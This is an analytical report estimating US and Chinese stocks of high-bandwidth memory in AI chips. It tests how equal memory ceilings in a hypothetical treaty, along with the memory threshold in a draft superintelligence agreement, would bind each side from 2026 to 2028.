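The H200 was supposed to replace it. Washington approved licences, and Bloomberg reported that shipments to China could reach 1 million chips under the January 2026 rule, but Epoch AI found that none had shipped by the end of Nvidia's fiscal quarter in January. In November, Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre chips in China in its forecast for the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia could still have sold some H200s there between February and October, but that forecast would be odd if sales had been large. Until Nvidia or the US government publishes a figure, zero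 is a better central estimate than 1 million.

A million H200s would hold 141 million GB, about six times the Chinese-made HBM in Huawei's 2026 chips (derived). A single licensing decision in Washington could therefore add more memory to China's fleet than CXMT's first years of production would.

Without the H200s, Huawei's 86 million GB would bring the Chinese fleet to about 460 million GB at the end of 2026 (derived). Cambricon might add a little more. It aimed to make 500,000 chips this year, including up to 300,000 of its two most advanced models, which would need 24 million GB at 80 GB each. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, only about 7 million GB of CXMT's output would be left for all of Huawei's competitors (derived), so Cambricon would need foreign stacks or a different kind of memory to meet its target.

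The American fleet has grown much faster. If 80% of Nvidia's 2026 chips go to the United States, the total will reach about 2.9 billion GB, even without any chips from Google, Amazon or AMD (derived). Google's contribution is no longer small. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter. If each carried as much memory as a v7, they would hold roughly 150 million GB (derived), nearly twice the HBM in Huawei's chips for the whole year.

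The American lead in installed memory has therefore widened from about 4 to 1 at the end of 2025 to at least 6 to 1 at the end of 2026. If China did receive a million H200s, the 2026 ratio would be just under 5 to 1, using the same minimum figure for the United States (derived). These figures assume that neither side retires any chips, and they leave out chips smuggled into China in 2026, for which there is no good estimate yet.

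### Rules for whose chip is whose

Suppose an American cloud company owns a B300 in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese AI developer. The chip would count as American under a treaty that counts chips by owner, Chinese under one that counts by user, and neither under one that counts by location.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by owner, wherever they are. It credits rented chips to the cloud company and leaves out unsold inventory. Counting by user instead would change the American total little, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent mostly from other American companies, but counting by location would change it more. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The cloud company CoreWeave and Elon Musk's xAI add about 8 percentage points, using the world total of 17.1 million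 H100-equivalents from Stanford HAI (2026). American companies thus own nearly 80%, while 72% is located in the United States. The two figures come from different datasets and dates, but a gap of 7 points would be about 150 million GB, or two-fifths of the memory in China's fleet at the end of 2025 (derived).

For China, the most important choice is whether to count chips that its companies rent abroad. American export rules have generally permitted these rentals, although the November 2026 rule requires licences for some of the chips. Epoch AI leaves offshore rentals out of its estimates of both Chinese ownership and smuggling, and there is no reliable public total. The table below therefore uses an assumed total of 100 million GB, equal to the memory in about 350,000 B300s, to show the effect of counting them. Each later row differs from the first only in its counting rule, and all the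 figures are derived.

| What counts at the end of 2025 | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips on each country's soil, including smuggled ones | 1.5 billion GB | 0.37 billion GB | 4.1 to 1 |
| Leave out smuggled chips | 1.5 billion GB | 0.30 billion GB | 5.0 to 1 |
| Add Huawei's loose stacks | 1.5 billion GB | 0.44 billion GB | 3.4 to 1 |
| Credit China with 0.1 billion GB rented in third countries | 1.5 billion GB | 0.47 billion GB | 3.2 to 1 |
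| Credit China with 0.1 billion GB rented in the United States | 1.4 billion GB | 0.47 billion GB | 3.0 to 1 |

If Chinese companies rented 370 million GB in third countries, counting by user would double China's total and halve the ratio. Beijing would then have a reason to prefer counting by location, and Washington to prefer counting by user (inference). Counting by user would also be harder to verify. Inspectors can count the chips in a building, but they would need the cloud company's customer records to identify the users, who can change daily.

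A rule on loose stacks would also affect the two countries unequally. Stacks meant for Nvidia are mostly in Korea or Taiwan until a packaging firm mounts them, so a count by location would add very little to the American total. China's loose stacks are in China, so they would all count, including those that packaging firms later ruin. If packaging ruins one-fifth of stacks, as Epoch AI assumes, counting stacks before packaging gives 25% more memory than counting finished chips (derived).

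Finished but unsold chips raise the same issue. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in inventory at the start of 2026, holding about 99 million GB of HBM (derived). Epoch AI's fleet estimates exclude them but include chips that Nvidia has delivered to a server assembler, though these may take weeks or months to start running in a data centre. Nvidia is shipping about 140 million GB a month in 2026 (derived), so counting chips a month earlier or later would change the total by more than all the HBM in Huawei's chips for the year.

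## Working out whom a ceiling would bind, and when

The simplest way to test an equal ceiling is to use Nvidia as a proxy for the United States and Huawei as a proxy for China. Nvidia's 2026 chips will carry about 1.7 billion GB of HBM, and Huawei's will carry about 86 million GB.

### Three annual ceilings in 2026

A ceiling of 100 million GB a year would force Nvidia to cut its planned HBM by about 94%. The allowance would be enough for roughly 350,000 of its B300 chips, whereas Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips of all kinds this year. Huawei could proceed as planned, with 14 million GB to spare (derived).

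Under a cap of 500 million GB, Nvidia would still lose about 70%, while the cap would allow Huawei nearly six times as much HBM as it will actually put into its chips (derived). Nvidia could use all of the extra 400 million GB, but Huawei couldn't use any of it in 2026 because it has no way to get that much memory.

A ceiling of 2 billion GB binds neither company. Nvidia could even grow by nearly a fifth before reaching it (derived).

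### What the two companies leave out

Nvidia is an imperfect stand-in because it sells to the whole world and American data centres also buy chips from Google, Amazon and AMD. The United States acquired 78% of the world's new AI computing power in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI's customs data, as reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). World HBM output this year is about 3.3 billion GB, and 78% of that would be 2.6 billion GB (derived).

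This changes the result for the highest ceiling, two billion GB, which would not bind Nvidia but would force the United States to cut its additions by more than a fifth (derived). The American share of memory is probably a little below its share of computing power, since China's chips carry a lot of memory for their speed. But this ceiling would bind as long as the United States took more than about 61% of the world's HBM (derived). The substitution matters less at the two lower ceilings, where the American cut would be 96% instead of 94%, and 81% instead of 70% (derived).

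The lowest ceiling, 100 million GB, could bind China, depending on chip imports and the treaty's terms. Huawei alone would be 14 million GB below it, but counting the other Chinese chip designers' share of CXMT's output leaves about 7 million GB. About 50,000 imported H200s would use that up (derived). If the treaty counted chips by location and Nvidia shipped in one year the million H200s that the January 2026 rule could allow, those chips alone would exceed the ceiling. If the treaty's definition of HBM included the cheaper memory in the 950PR, Huawei's total would rise to 182 million GB, and the ceiling would cut it by 45% (derived).

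Unless the treaty leaves out the 950PR, we therefore can't safely conclude that the ceiling would leave Huawei unaffected in 2026. That conclusion extends to China as a whole only if few foreign chips get in as well.

### The same ceilings in 2028

Epoch AI's smuggling scenario implies that Huawei will receive about 267 million GB of Chinese-made HBM in 2028. That figure comes from a rounded dollar amount, so it is worth checking against Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei's 2028 chips will have the total memory bandwidth of 2.8 million H100s. At about 3.35 TB/s per H100, that is 9.4 million TB/s. If Huawei's chips have the same ratio of memory to bandwidth as the announced Ascend 960, which has 288 GB and 9.6 TB/s, they would hold about 280 million GB (derived). The same method gives 24 million GB for 2026, close to the 23 million in Epoch AI's chip count. Both 2028 figures come from one model,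 so their agreement confirms the conversion to gigabytes but not the forecast.

| Annual ceiling | Nvidia in 2026 | Huawei in 2026 | Nvidia in 2028 | Huawei in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned HBM | 1.7 billion GB | 86 million GB | 2.9 billion GB | 267 million GB |
| 100 million GB | Cut of 94% | Room for 1.2 times its plans | Cut of 97% | Cut of 63% |
| 500 million GB | Cut of 70% | Room for 5.8 times | Cut of 83% | Room for 1.9 times |
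| 2 billion GB | No cut | Room for 23 times | Cut of about 30% | Room for 7.5 times |

All the figures in the table are derived. Huawei's 2028 total, unlike its 2026 total, excludes foreign memory, so any smuggled or licensed memory in 2028 would deepen the cut required by the cap or reduce the room left under it.

The lowest ceiling, 100 million GB, would not limit Huawei in 2026, but by 2028 it would cut Huawei's planned output by more than half. It would be stricter for China as a whole, because all Chinese chip designers would have to share it. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, CXMT and XMC would together make about 390 million GB in 2028, so the ceiling would mean a cut of 74% (derived).

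The effect of the highest ceiling, 2 billion GB, also changes over time, but for Nvidia. If Nvidia's HBM grows at a steady rate between the two years, it will pass that ceiling in 2027 (derived). The ceiling would bind no one when the two governments signed it, but a year later it would bind Nvidia while still leaving Huawei ample room.

An equal ceiling generally binds the richer side first, and binds it immediately if the ceiling is lower than what that side already adds. The poorer side gives up nothing until its growth reaches the ceiling, which then binds it too.

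### A ceiling on everything installed

Under a stock ceiling, the side with more memory may have to retire working chips. At the end of 2026, the American fleet will hold at least 2.9 billion GB and the Chinese fleet about 460 million GB, counting by location and assuming no H200 sales. The table shows the effects of three stock ceilings and a freeze from the start of 2027. All its figures are derived.

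| Rule | United States | China | When it binds China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock ceiling of 0.5 billion GB | Must retire at least 2.4 billion GB (83%) | May add 40 million GB | April 2027, or July if CXMT is six months late |
| Stock ceiling of 1 billion GB | Must retire at least 1.9 billion GB (66%) | May add 540 million GB | Early 2029 |
| Stock ceiling of 3 billion GB | May add 0.1 billion GB at most | May add 2.5 billion GB | After 2030 |
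| Freeze at present holdings | Keeps everything, adds nothing | Keeps everything, adds nothing | At once |

Scrapping old equipment would not be enough to meet the lower ceilings. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports that AI chips generally last several years and sales have grown so fast that the last two years' shipments make up most of the world's stock. The United States had about 1.5 billion GB of memory at the end of 2025. Even if it scrapped all of that, it would still have to retire 400 million GB in chips less than a year old to get below 1 billion GB (derived).

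States have agreed to this kind of sacrifice before. As *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 named the ships its parties had to scrap. The American stock of AI chips exceeds ten million, so a similar list would have to name data centres or run to millions of serial numbers. Chips are also easier to move abroad than naval power was, so under a count by location the United States could comply by shipping its chips to Canada.

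China is so close to the lowest stock ceiling that it could be above or below it. Its fleet could hold about 390 to 630 million GB (derived), depending mostly on how many Nvidia chips have been smuggled in. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If that is the power of whole data centres, which Epoch AI says draw roughly twice the rated power of their chips, it corresponds to about 1.1 million chips of the H100 or H200 type. These would hold 86 to 151 million GB, whereas the central estimate assumes 70 million for smuggled chips (derived). At the upper end of that range, China too would have to start retiring chips on the first day.

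A treaty that counted memory by owner and excluded smuggled chips would give China more time before a ceiling binds. On that basis, Chinese companies held a little over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, about half of China's share by location. Excluding 70 million GB of smuggled memory would move the date when the lowest stock ceiling would bind China from April to about September 2027 (derived).

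### A freeze at present holdings

A freeze would give the United States more than six times China's allowance. It would also shift the initial burden from the United States to China. The United States would retire nothing, while China would have to stop building just as CXMT begins to deliver. Under the 1 billion GB ceiling, the United States would have to retire two-thirds of its memory, and China could build freely until early 2029.

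Over the first two years, though, the freeze would reduce the two countries' fleets by similar proportions. Without it, the American fleet would reach about 7 billion GB by the end of 2028 if four-fifths of Nvidia's chips keep going to the United States. China's would reach about 950 million GB from domestic memory alone. The freeze would therefore leave the American fleet 59% smaller than expected, and China's 52% smaller (derived).

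Without a treaty, the American lead would have grown from about 6.3 to 1 to 7.4 to 1 (derived), so for those two years the freeze would stop China from falling further behind. It would hurt China's relative position if it lasted until Chinese output was growing faster than American purchases. On present forecasts that could happen around the end of the decade, but those forecasts are weak.

### How far the date moves

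The date on which a ceiling binds China depends on uncertain forecasts, so the test below measures how much that date moves when the forecasts change. It covers annual ceilings and counts only Chinese-made HBM. A ceiling binds in the month when CXMT and XMC's combined output over the previous twelve months first exceeds it.

The central case uses the wafer forecast by Wang and colleagues, an overall yield of about 25%, and a five-month delay between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. It adds 10% for XMC. It assumes that CXMT's HBM wafer starts rise linearly after 2028 to 304,000 a month at the end of 2030, the figure implied by Citrini's capacity forecast.

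China would reach the ceiling of 100 million GB if CXMT started about 225,000 HBM wafers in twelve months, assuming each wafer yields 404 GB and XMC adds a tenth to CXMT's output. In the central case, CXMT starts that many in the year ending in mid-January 2027. The last of that memory is in finished chips five months later, in June, and the ceiling then binds. The table repeats this calculation with other assumptions, and all its dates are derived.

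| Assumption | 100 million GB a year binds China in | 500 million GB a year binds China in |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | June 2027 | September 2029 |
| Yield of 20% | August 2027 | January 2030 |
| Yield of 60% throughout | December 2026 | March 2028 |
| Yield rising from 25% to 60% over 2027 and 2028 | June 2027 | November 2028 |
| Half the forecast wafers | March 2028 | October 2030 |
| Half as many wafers again | March 2027 | January 2029 |
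| Yield of 60%, half the wafers | April 2027 | May 2029 |
| Yield of 60%, half as many wafers again | September 2026 | September 2027 |
| Central case, six months late | December 2027 | March 2030 |

Some of these rows are already impossible. With high yield and extra wafers, the lower ceiling would bind in September 2026, when CXMT had not yet begun even limited production of HBM3E. A 60% yield throughout is also too optimistic, because Reuters' sources put the yield at 20% to 30% in October. The row with a rising yield is a fairer guide to what CXMT's engineers might achieve.

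In that row, the date for the lower ceiling does not move, because CXMT would reach 100 million GB before better yields had time to make much difference. That date depends on how many wafers CXMT starts and whether it starts them on time. The date for the higher ceiling moves forward by ten months.

In the rows that are still possible, the lower ceiling binds between March 2027 and March 2028. Given how late CXMT has been, the second half of 2027 is the most reasonable expectation. The date could slip further if Reuters' yield range covers only wafer processing and excludes stacking losses. An overall yield of 14% would push the date to January 2028 even if CXMT kept to the wafer forecast (derived).

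Doubling the whole wafer forecast, in line with the most optimistic forecasts, such as the 60,000 wafers a month that Wccftech reported for HBM3, would make the lower ceiling bind in January 2027, only five months earlier than in the central case (derived).

A Council on Foreign Relations report, relayed by TrendForce, provides another high case. It makes what it calls highly optimistic assumptions about Huawei's output, ending with four million chips in 2027. With 96 GB of HBM in each, those chips would need 384 million GB, about three times what Huawei would receive from CXMT and XMC that year in the central case (derived). Huawei could make that many chips only by using a lot of foreign memory or by building many of them without HBM. If it used foreign memory, the lower ceiling would bind early in 2027, whatever CXMT did.

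A negotiator can have little confidence in any date for when the 500 million GB ceiling would bind. The possible rows run from November 2028 to October 2030, and the later dates assume that CXMT keeps expanding quickly after 2028. If CXMT reached only half the forecast wafers and then stopped expanding, its output and XMC's would level off at about 270 million GB a year, and this ceiling would never bind (derived). In the central case, output does not reach the 2 billion GB ceiling before 2031. A higher ceiling is looser, and its date is also harder to judge because it depends on forecasts further into the future.

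The American results are much less sensitive to errors in the estimates. Most of the uncertainty ranges in Epoch AI's chip sales data run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to 1.5 times it. With the same margin, Nvidia's 2026 total could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.5 billion GB. A ceiling of 100 million GB would then cut that total by 91% to 96%, and a ceiling of 500 million GB would cut it by 56% to 80% (derived). Both ceilings would bind the United States under any plausible error. A ceiling of 2 billion GB falls within the range, so it may or may not bind Nvidia this year.

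### Common mistakes

A memory ceiling set at the same number for everyone does not burden everyone equally. In 2026, a limit of 100 million GB would cut Nvidia's planned memory by 94% but would not reduce Huawei's.

Another easy mistake is to judge the ceiling on one year's data. Under the same ceiling, an American official looking only at 2026 would conclude that China had conceded nothing, while a Chinese official looking only at 2028 would conclude that the treaty took away most of the country's planned HBM.

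2026 is a particularly poor year to judge by. Nearly three-quarters of the HBM in Huawei's chips this year is foreign, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile that supplied most of that foreign memory to run out. If CXMT is six months late, Huawei would receive about 76 million GB of Chinese-made HBM in 2027 (derived), less than the 86 million GB it is using now from all sources. Huawei would then appear to have stopped growing between 2026 and 2027, shortly before its domestic supply more than doubled.

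Comparing the percentage cuts alone is also misleading, because they start from different baselines. Nvidia's 94% cut would fall on chips it already makes and sells, while Huawei's 63% cut in 2028 would fall on forecast production. Huawei would keep 100 million GB, more than four times the Chinese-made HBM in its 2026 chips (derived). China would be giving up growth that may never happen, which is probably easier to accept than closing factories, though a government that had spent a decade paying for that growth might disagree (inference).

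CXMT earns higher margins on ordinary DRAM than on HBM, so a cut in HBM would not mean an equal loss for the company. If prices stayed as they are, a binding ceiling would push CXMT back toward its more profitable product, and the loss would fall on Huawei and the other chip designers that need HBM.

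## Working out what equal memory leaves each side able to do

With equal memory, the United States would still have more computing power than China, because Nvidia's chips have more computing speed per gigabyte than Huawei's, and the difference is growing. An equal cap would therefore remove only the part of the American lead that comes from having more memory.

Epoch AI has estimated how large that part is. The table compares everything Nvidia makes with what Huawei could make from Chinese HBM alone.

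| Nvidia's output as a multiple of Huawei's | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 | 11 |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7 | about 9 |
| Total compute | about 200 | about 100 |
| Bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 | 2.9 |
| Total bandwidth | 71 | 32 |

Total compute is usable HBM multiplied by compute per gigabyte. In 2026, Nvidia has a 73-fold advantage in usable HBM and a 2.7-fold advantage in compute per gigabyte, which together give it about a 200-fold advantage in new compute. If both companies had the same amount of HBM, only the advantage in compute per gigabyte would remain. Nvidia's advantage in new compute would then fall to 2.7-fold in 2026, and from about 100-fold to 9-fold in 2028.

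Without a treaty, the American advantage halves between 2026 and 2028 because CXMT is expanding. If both countries had equal memory, the advantage would more than triple because Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's, which would widen the gap in what each country could do with the same number of gigabytes.

The 200-fold figure overstates how much a ceiling would change in 2026, because it leaves out Huawei's chips with foreign HBM and the 950PR's cheaper memory. Nvidia's advantage is about 25-fold when all of Huawei's output is counted.

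These figures describe new chips, so they suit an annual ceiling. The effect of a stock ceiling depends on the installed fleets. At the end of 2025, the United States had about 72% of the world's AI computing power and 1.5 billion GB of memory, while China had about 10% and 0.37 billion GB. The American fleet therefore had about 1.8 times as much compute per gigabyte as China's (derived). Each side could raise its compute per gigabyte by retiring the chips with the most memory for their speed, which in China would be Nvidia's H20s.

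### Which work follows compute and which follows bandwidth

Reading prompts depends mostly on compute and writing replies mostly on bandwidth, as with Huawei's two 950 chips. The first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, also depends mostly on compute. Reinforcement learning, a later stage, needs both compute and bandwidth because the model must write many answers and then learn from them.

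With equal memory in 2026, China could generate about as much text as the United States, but the United States could process 2.7 times as many prompts or do 2.7 times as much early training. By 2028, the United States could also generate nearly three times as much text as China.

Equal gigabytes would make the two sides equal in only one ability, which is how much they can hold in memory at once. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each fills 1,000 GB, so 100 million GB can hold at most 100,000 copies of it, whoever made the chips. Memory capacity limits the stored context of long conversations in the same way.

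These are all ratings on paper, and software can change actual performance by more than 2.7-fold. Epoch AI cites a test in which changing only the software that runs the model raised an Nvidia rack's output nearly fivefold. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. The real American advantage at equal memory is therefore probably larger than 2.7-fold, at least in training.

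### Spending a fixed allowance on the best chips

The 2.7-fold figure is an average over the chips Nvidia is making this year, mainly the B300 and the newer Rubin. It implies that about a quarter of those chips are Rubins (derived). But a company with a fixed allowance of memory has no reason to keep that mix, and would use its allowance for the chip that does the most with each gigabyte.

| Chip | Memory | H100-equivalents per 100 GB | Bandwidth per GB |
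|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT, smaller version | 96 GB | 0.53 | 42 GB/s |
| Ascend 950DT, larger version | 144 GB | 0.35 | 28 GB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 0.8 to 0.9 | 28 GB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 3.1 | 67 GB/s |

The last two columns are derived. The Rubin row uses Nvidia's specification for a data centre of 40,000 Rubins, which works out to 17.5 petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second) per chip on 8-bit numbers. The B300 reaches about 4.5 to 5 petaflops, depending on the server.

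If Nvidia filled a 2026 ceiling entirely with Rubins and Huawei filled it with the smaller 950DT, the American side would have 5.8 times the compute and 1.6 times the bandwidth (derived). This assumes the ceiling is low enough for Nvidia to make enough Rubins to fill it. To fill a ceiling of 100 million GB, Nvidia would need about 350,000 Rubins, or about 6% of the 5.9 million chips it is expected to make this year.

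Huawei's bandwidth per gigabyte is close to Nvidia's only with the smaller version of the 950DT. The larger version has the same bandwidth but 50% more memory. If Huawei shipped only that version, Nvidia's current mix would have 1.4 times Huawei's bandwidth per gigabyte instead of 0.96 times, and 4 times its compute per gigabyte instead of 2.7 times (derived).

Nvidia has since lowered Rubin's bandwidth specification. Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026) found that the datasheet now gives 19.2 TB/s, down from the 22 TB/s in Epoch AI's analysis. Memory capacity is still 288 GB. The change would reduce the 0.96 to about 0.90 (derived), slightly in Huawei's favour.

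### Redesigning chips around scarce memory

The HBM shortage is already pushing Nvidia toward chips with less memory, which a cap in gigabytes would also favor. Nvidia first planned to give Rubin Ultra, its next chip after Rubin, as much as 1 terabyte of memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* describes test versions with as little as 192 GB. In August, TrendForce (2026) listed four options in *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027*, with stacks of eight or twelve dies in either HBM4 or HBM4E, and said Nvidia had not chosen one. A month later, Wang (2026) reported in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* that Nvidia was moving toward eight dies.

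That decision strongly affects the balance in 2028. Epoch AI's central estimate is a Rubin Ultra with 256 GB that is slightly faster than Rubin. That chip would have nearly 11 times the compute per gigabyte of Huawei's planned Ascend 960. With 192 GB and the same speed, it would have about 14 times as much. With the original terabyte and twice Rubin's speed, it would have only about 5 times as much (all derived). The 9-fold advantage in the first table, which averages over several chips, is therefore quite uncertain.

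Shorter stacks are especially attractive under a cap measured in gigabytes. An eight-die stack holds a third less memory than a twelve-die stack but can have the same connection to the processor, and so the same bandwidth. A company that switched from twelve dies to eight could make 50% more chips from the same allowance, each with the same bandwidth as before (derived). Huawei has already done this with the smaller 950DT.

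The drawback is that each chip holds less of a model. The trillion-parameter model above would fit on four chips with 288 GB each, but would need six with 192 GB or eleven with 96 GB (derived). *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026) notes that cloud companies may have to reconsider how many chips they need for large models. The chips must also exchange more data with one another. Huawei may cope with this better than its individual chips suggest, because it connects thousands of them in one system. Many large models consist of "experts", only a few of which are used for each token, and spreading the experts over more chips lets each chip hold fewer of them.

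Huawei could also put more processor silicon beside each gigabyte of memory, but Epoch AI points out that the bottleneck could then move from memory to wafers from SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's processor dies. To match Nvidia's compute per gigabyte in 2028, Huawei would have to cut the 960's memory from 288 GB to about 32 GB, or put nine times as much silicon beside the same memory (derived).

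Die size and defect rate give a rough estimate of how many wafers this would take. SMIC is due to make the 960 on the same process as the 950, which has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. If doubling the speed takes twice the silicon, the 960 needs four such dies. Epoch AI illustrates SMIC's defect rate with a 137-square-millimetre phone chip, of which 70% work. At that defect rate, about 35% of the larger dies would work, or around 50 per wafer (derived).

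| Annual ceiling in 2028 | Logic wafers a month for the 960 as planned | Logic wafers a month to match Nvidia's compute per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million GB | 2,300 | 21,000 |
| 500 million GB | 11,000 | 104,000 |

These derived figures assume that Huawei has enough HBM to fill the ceiling, which is doubtful for the higher ceiling. Their accuracy also depends on the assumed defect rate, but the difference between the rows does not depend on it. A low ceiling would give Huawei a much better chance of making up for its slower chips with extra silicon.

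Nvidia could do the same more easily. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's processors, fits about twice as many transistors into each square millimetre as SMIC does. A ceiling of 100 million GB would also leave Nvidia with far more processor silicon than it had memory for. If both companies kept reducing the memory on each chip, the balance would depend less on the ceiling and increasingly on who could make the most logic silicon, where the American side has the advantage.

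### Memory that an HBM-only ceiling would miss

If the 950PR uses LPDDR rather than HBM, about 96 million GB of Huawei's accelerator memory in 2026 would not count toward a cap on HBM. That is more than the HBM in all of Huawei's other chips this year.

The table shows the effect under an HBM-only ceiling of 100 million GB in 2026, with Nvidia filling the ceiling and Huawei making the chips it already plans to make. All the figures are derived.

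| What each company makes | Compute, in H100-equivalents | Total bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, present mix of chips | 1.4 million | 3.8 million TB/s |
| Nvidia, only Rubins | 3.1 million | 6.7 million TB/s |
| Huawei, only chips with HBM | 0.5 million | 2.7 million TB/s |
| Huawei, including the 950PR | 0.9 million | 3.9 million TB/s |

Adding the 950PR reduces Nvidia's compute advantage from 2.7-fold to 1.6-fold if Nvidia keeps its present mix of chips, and gives Huawei slightly more total bandwidth. With Rubins alone, Nvidia would still have 3.5 times Huawei's compute. Total bandwidth also overstates what the 950PR can do, because each one generates text at 40% of the speed of a 950DT.

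The American side could use the same exemption. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell also has no HBM and roughly matches the 950PR, so about 750,000 of them would cancel out Huawei's gain. Epoch AI thinks American AI companies may already be using this chip to process prompts.

Ordinary memory is also scarce, but an HBM ceiling would ease that shortage. TrendForce reports that Nvidia halved the LPDDR in its Vera Rubin modules because it expects the shortage to last through 2027. If the ceiling cut Nvidia's HBM by 1.6 billion GB, memory makers could use the same wafers to make at least three times as much ordinary memory, or 4.8 billion GB (derived), once they had converted their production lines.

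Both sides would lose bandwidth by moving away from HBM, but Nvidia would lose more. A 950PR has 60% less bandwidth than a 950DT, while an RTX Pro 6000 has 80% less than a B300 and 92% less than a Rubin (derived). A treaty that limited only HBM would therefore restrict text generation more tightly than prompt reading.

American companies have two other kinds of memory that such a treaty would not cover. One is the LPDDR attached to the Vera processor that accompanies each pair of Rubins. Hashrate Index lists its capacity as 1.5 TB, before any halving, and its bandwidth as 1.2 TB/s. If a model's weights and context filled 100 GB, reading them from this memory would allow at most 12 tokens a second, compared with 192 from a Rubin's HBM (derived). The LPDDR is more useful for storing inactive conversations.

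The other is SRAM, very fast memory built into the processor itself. Wccftech lists Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU at 150 TB/s, nearly eight times a Rubin's bandwidth, but with only 500 MB of memory. Holding 100 GB would take 200 of these chips, which together have as many transistors as 58 Rubins (derived). Avoiding the cap this way takes a lot of logic silicon, but a country with plenty of it could generate text quickly without any HBM. China would find this much harder with SMIC's wafers.

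### A memory limit in a draft treaty

At least one draft treaty already contains a memory limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines a "covered chip cluster" as any group of connected chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of compute or more than 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Governments would have 120 days to move all such clusters into declared facilities open to inspection, but smaller clusters could stay outside them.

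This is a threshold for monitoring, not a national ceiling, and memory is secondary in it. According to the draft's notes, operations per second matter more than memory, and the memory limit is there to stop people from secretly training a model across many small sites. The memory limit is easy to overlook. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which set thresholds. It lists all of those thresholds in terms of compute, and gives the MIRI threshold as 16 H100s without mentioning memory.

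The two limits match for the H100 because the draft derives both from that chip. For other chips they can differ widely. The table counts compute at 8-bit precision, and its last three columns are derived.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips needed to exceed the compute limit | Chips needed to exceed the memory limit | Most compute allowed outside monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 17 | 17 | 16 H100-equivalents |
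| 950DT, smaller version | 96 GB | 32 | 14 | 6.6 |
| 950DT, larger version | 144 GB | 32 | 9 | 4.0 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 7 or 8 | 5 | 9 to 10 |
| Rubin | 288 GB | 2 | 5 | 8.8 |

A chip reaches the memory limit first if it has more than 80 GB for each H100-equivalent of compute. The larger 950DT has about 285 GB per H100-equivalent, so the draft covers a cluster of nine even though it has only about a quarter of the compute the draft would otherwise allow. The B300 also reaches the memory limit first, but by less. For Rubin, only the compute limit matters.

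The same memory limit therefore allows a user of B300s more than twice as much unmonitored compute as a user of the larger 950DT. An official comparing eight-chip servers could conclude instead that the rule favoured China, because eight B300s exceed the memory limit while eight 950DTs of either version exceed neither limit.

The draft also avoids the loophole in an HBM-only ceiling because it refers to "accelerator memory". That term would include the 950PR's 128 GB whether or not that memory is HBM, so eleven 950PRs would be covered (derived).

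The compute limit is ambiguous because the draft defines an H100-equivalent in two ways, by speed at 16-bit precision and by speed multiplied by the number of bits. The two definitions agree for the H100 but not for Rubin, which is unusually fast at low precision. Two Rubins exceed the limit if inspectors use the chip's 8-bit speed, but it takes four if they use its 16-bit speed (derived). The count under a memory limit is five with either definition, so a memory limit is easier to apply consistently, even though it treats different hardware unequally.

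## How Washington and Beijing might read the same ceiling

Nobody has proposed an equal HBM ceiling, and no official in either capital appears to have commented on one. The four readings below are therefore inferences from what officials and analysts have said about chips, export controls and arms control. All four are plausible because an official could reach almost any verdict depending on the year and measure they chose. A low ceiling would cut American memory at once and Chinese memory only later, but the United States would stay ahead in computing speed throughout.

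### The talks by early December 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They are due to meet a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AI has become more prominent in these meetings, but the published agreements cover incidents and military use, and they set no limits on hardware.

After the May meeting, a commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. In September the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for AI incidents. The White House did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new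 working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

The two governments published different names for the dialogue. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and named the forum accordingly. The Chinese State Council called it the AI Dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The next exchange was due "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one. It is unclear whether it took place. Such differences do little harm in a promise to talk, but if a treaty left room for two meanings of "HBM", 96 million GB of Huawei's memory could be in dispute this year.

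Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and rejected what he called a globalist scheme of control. An agreement with inspectors would have to overcome that objection however high the ceiling was set.

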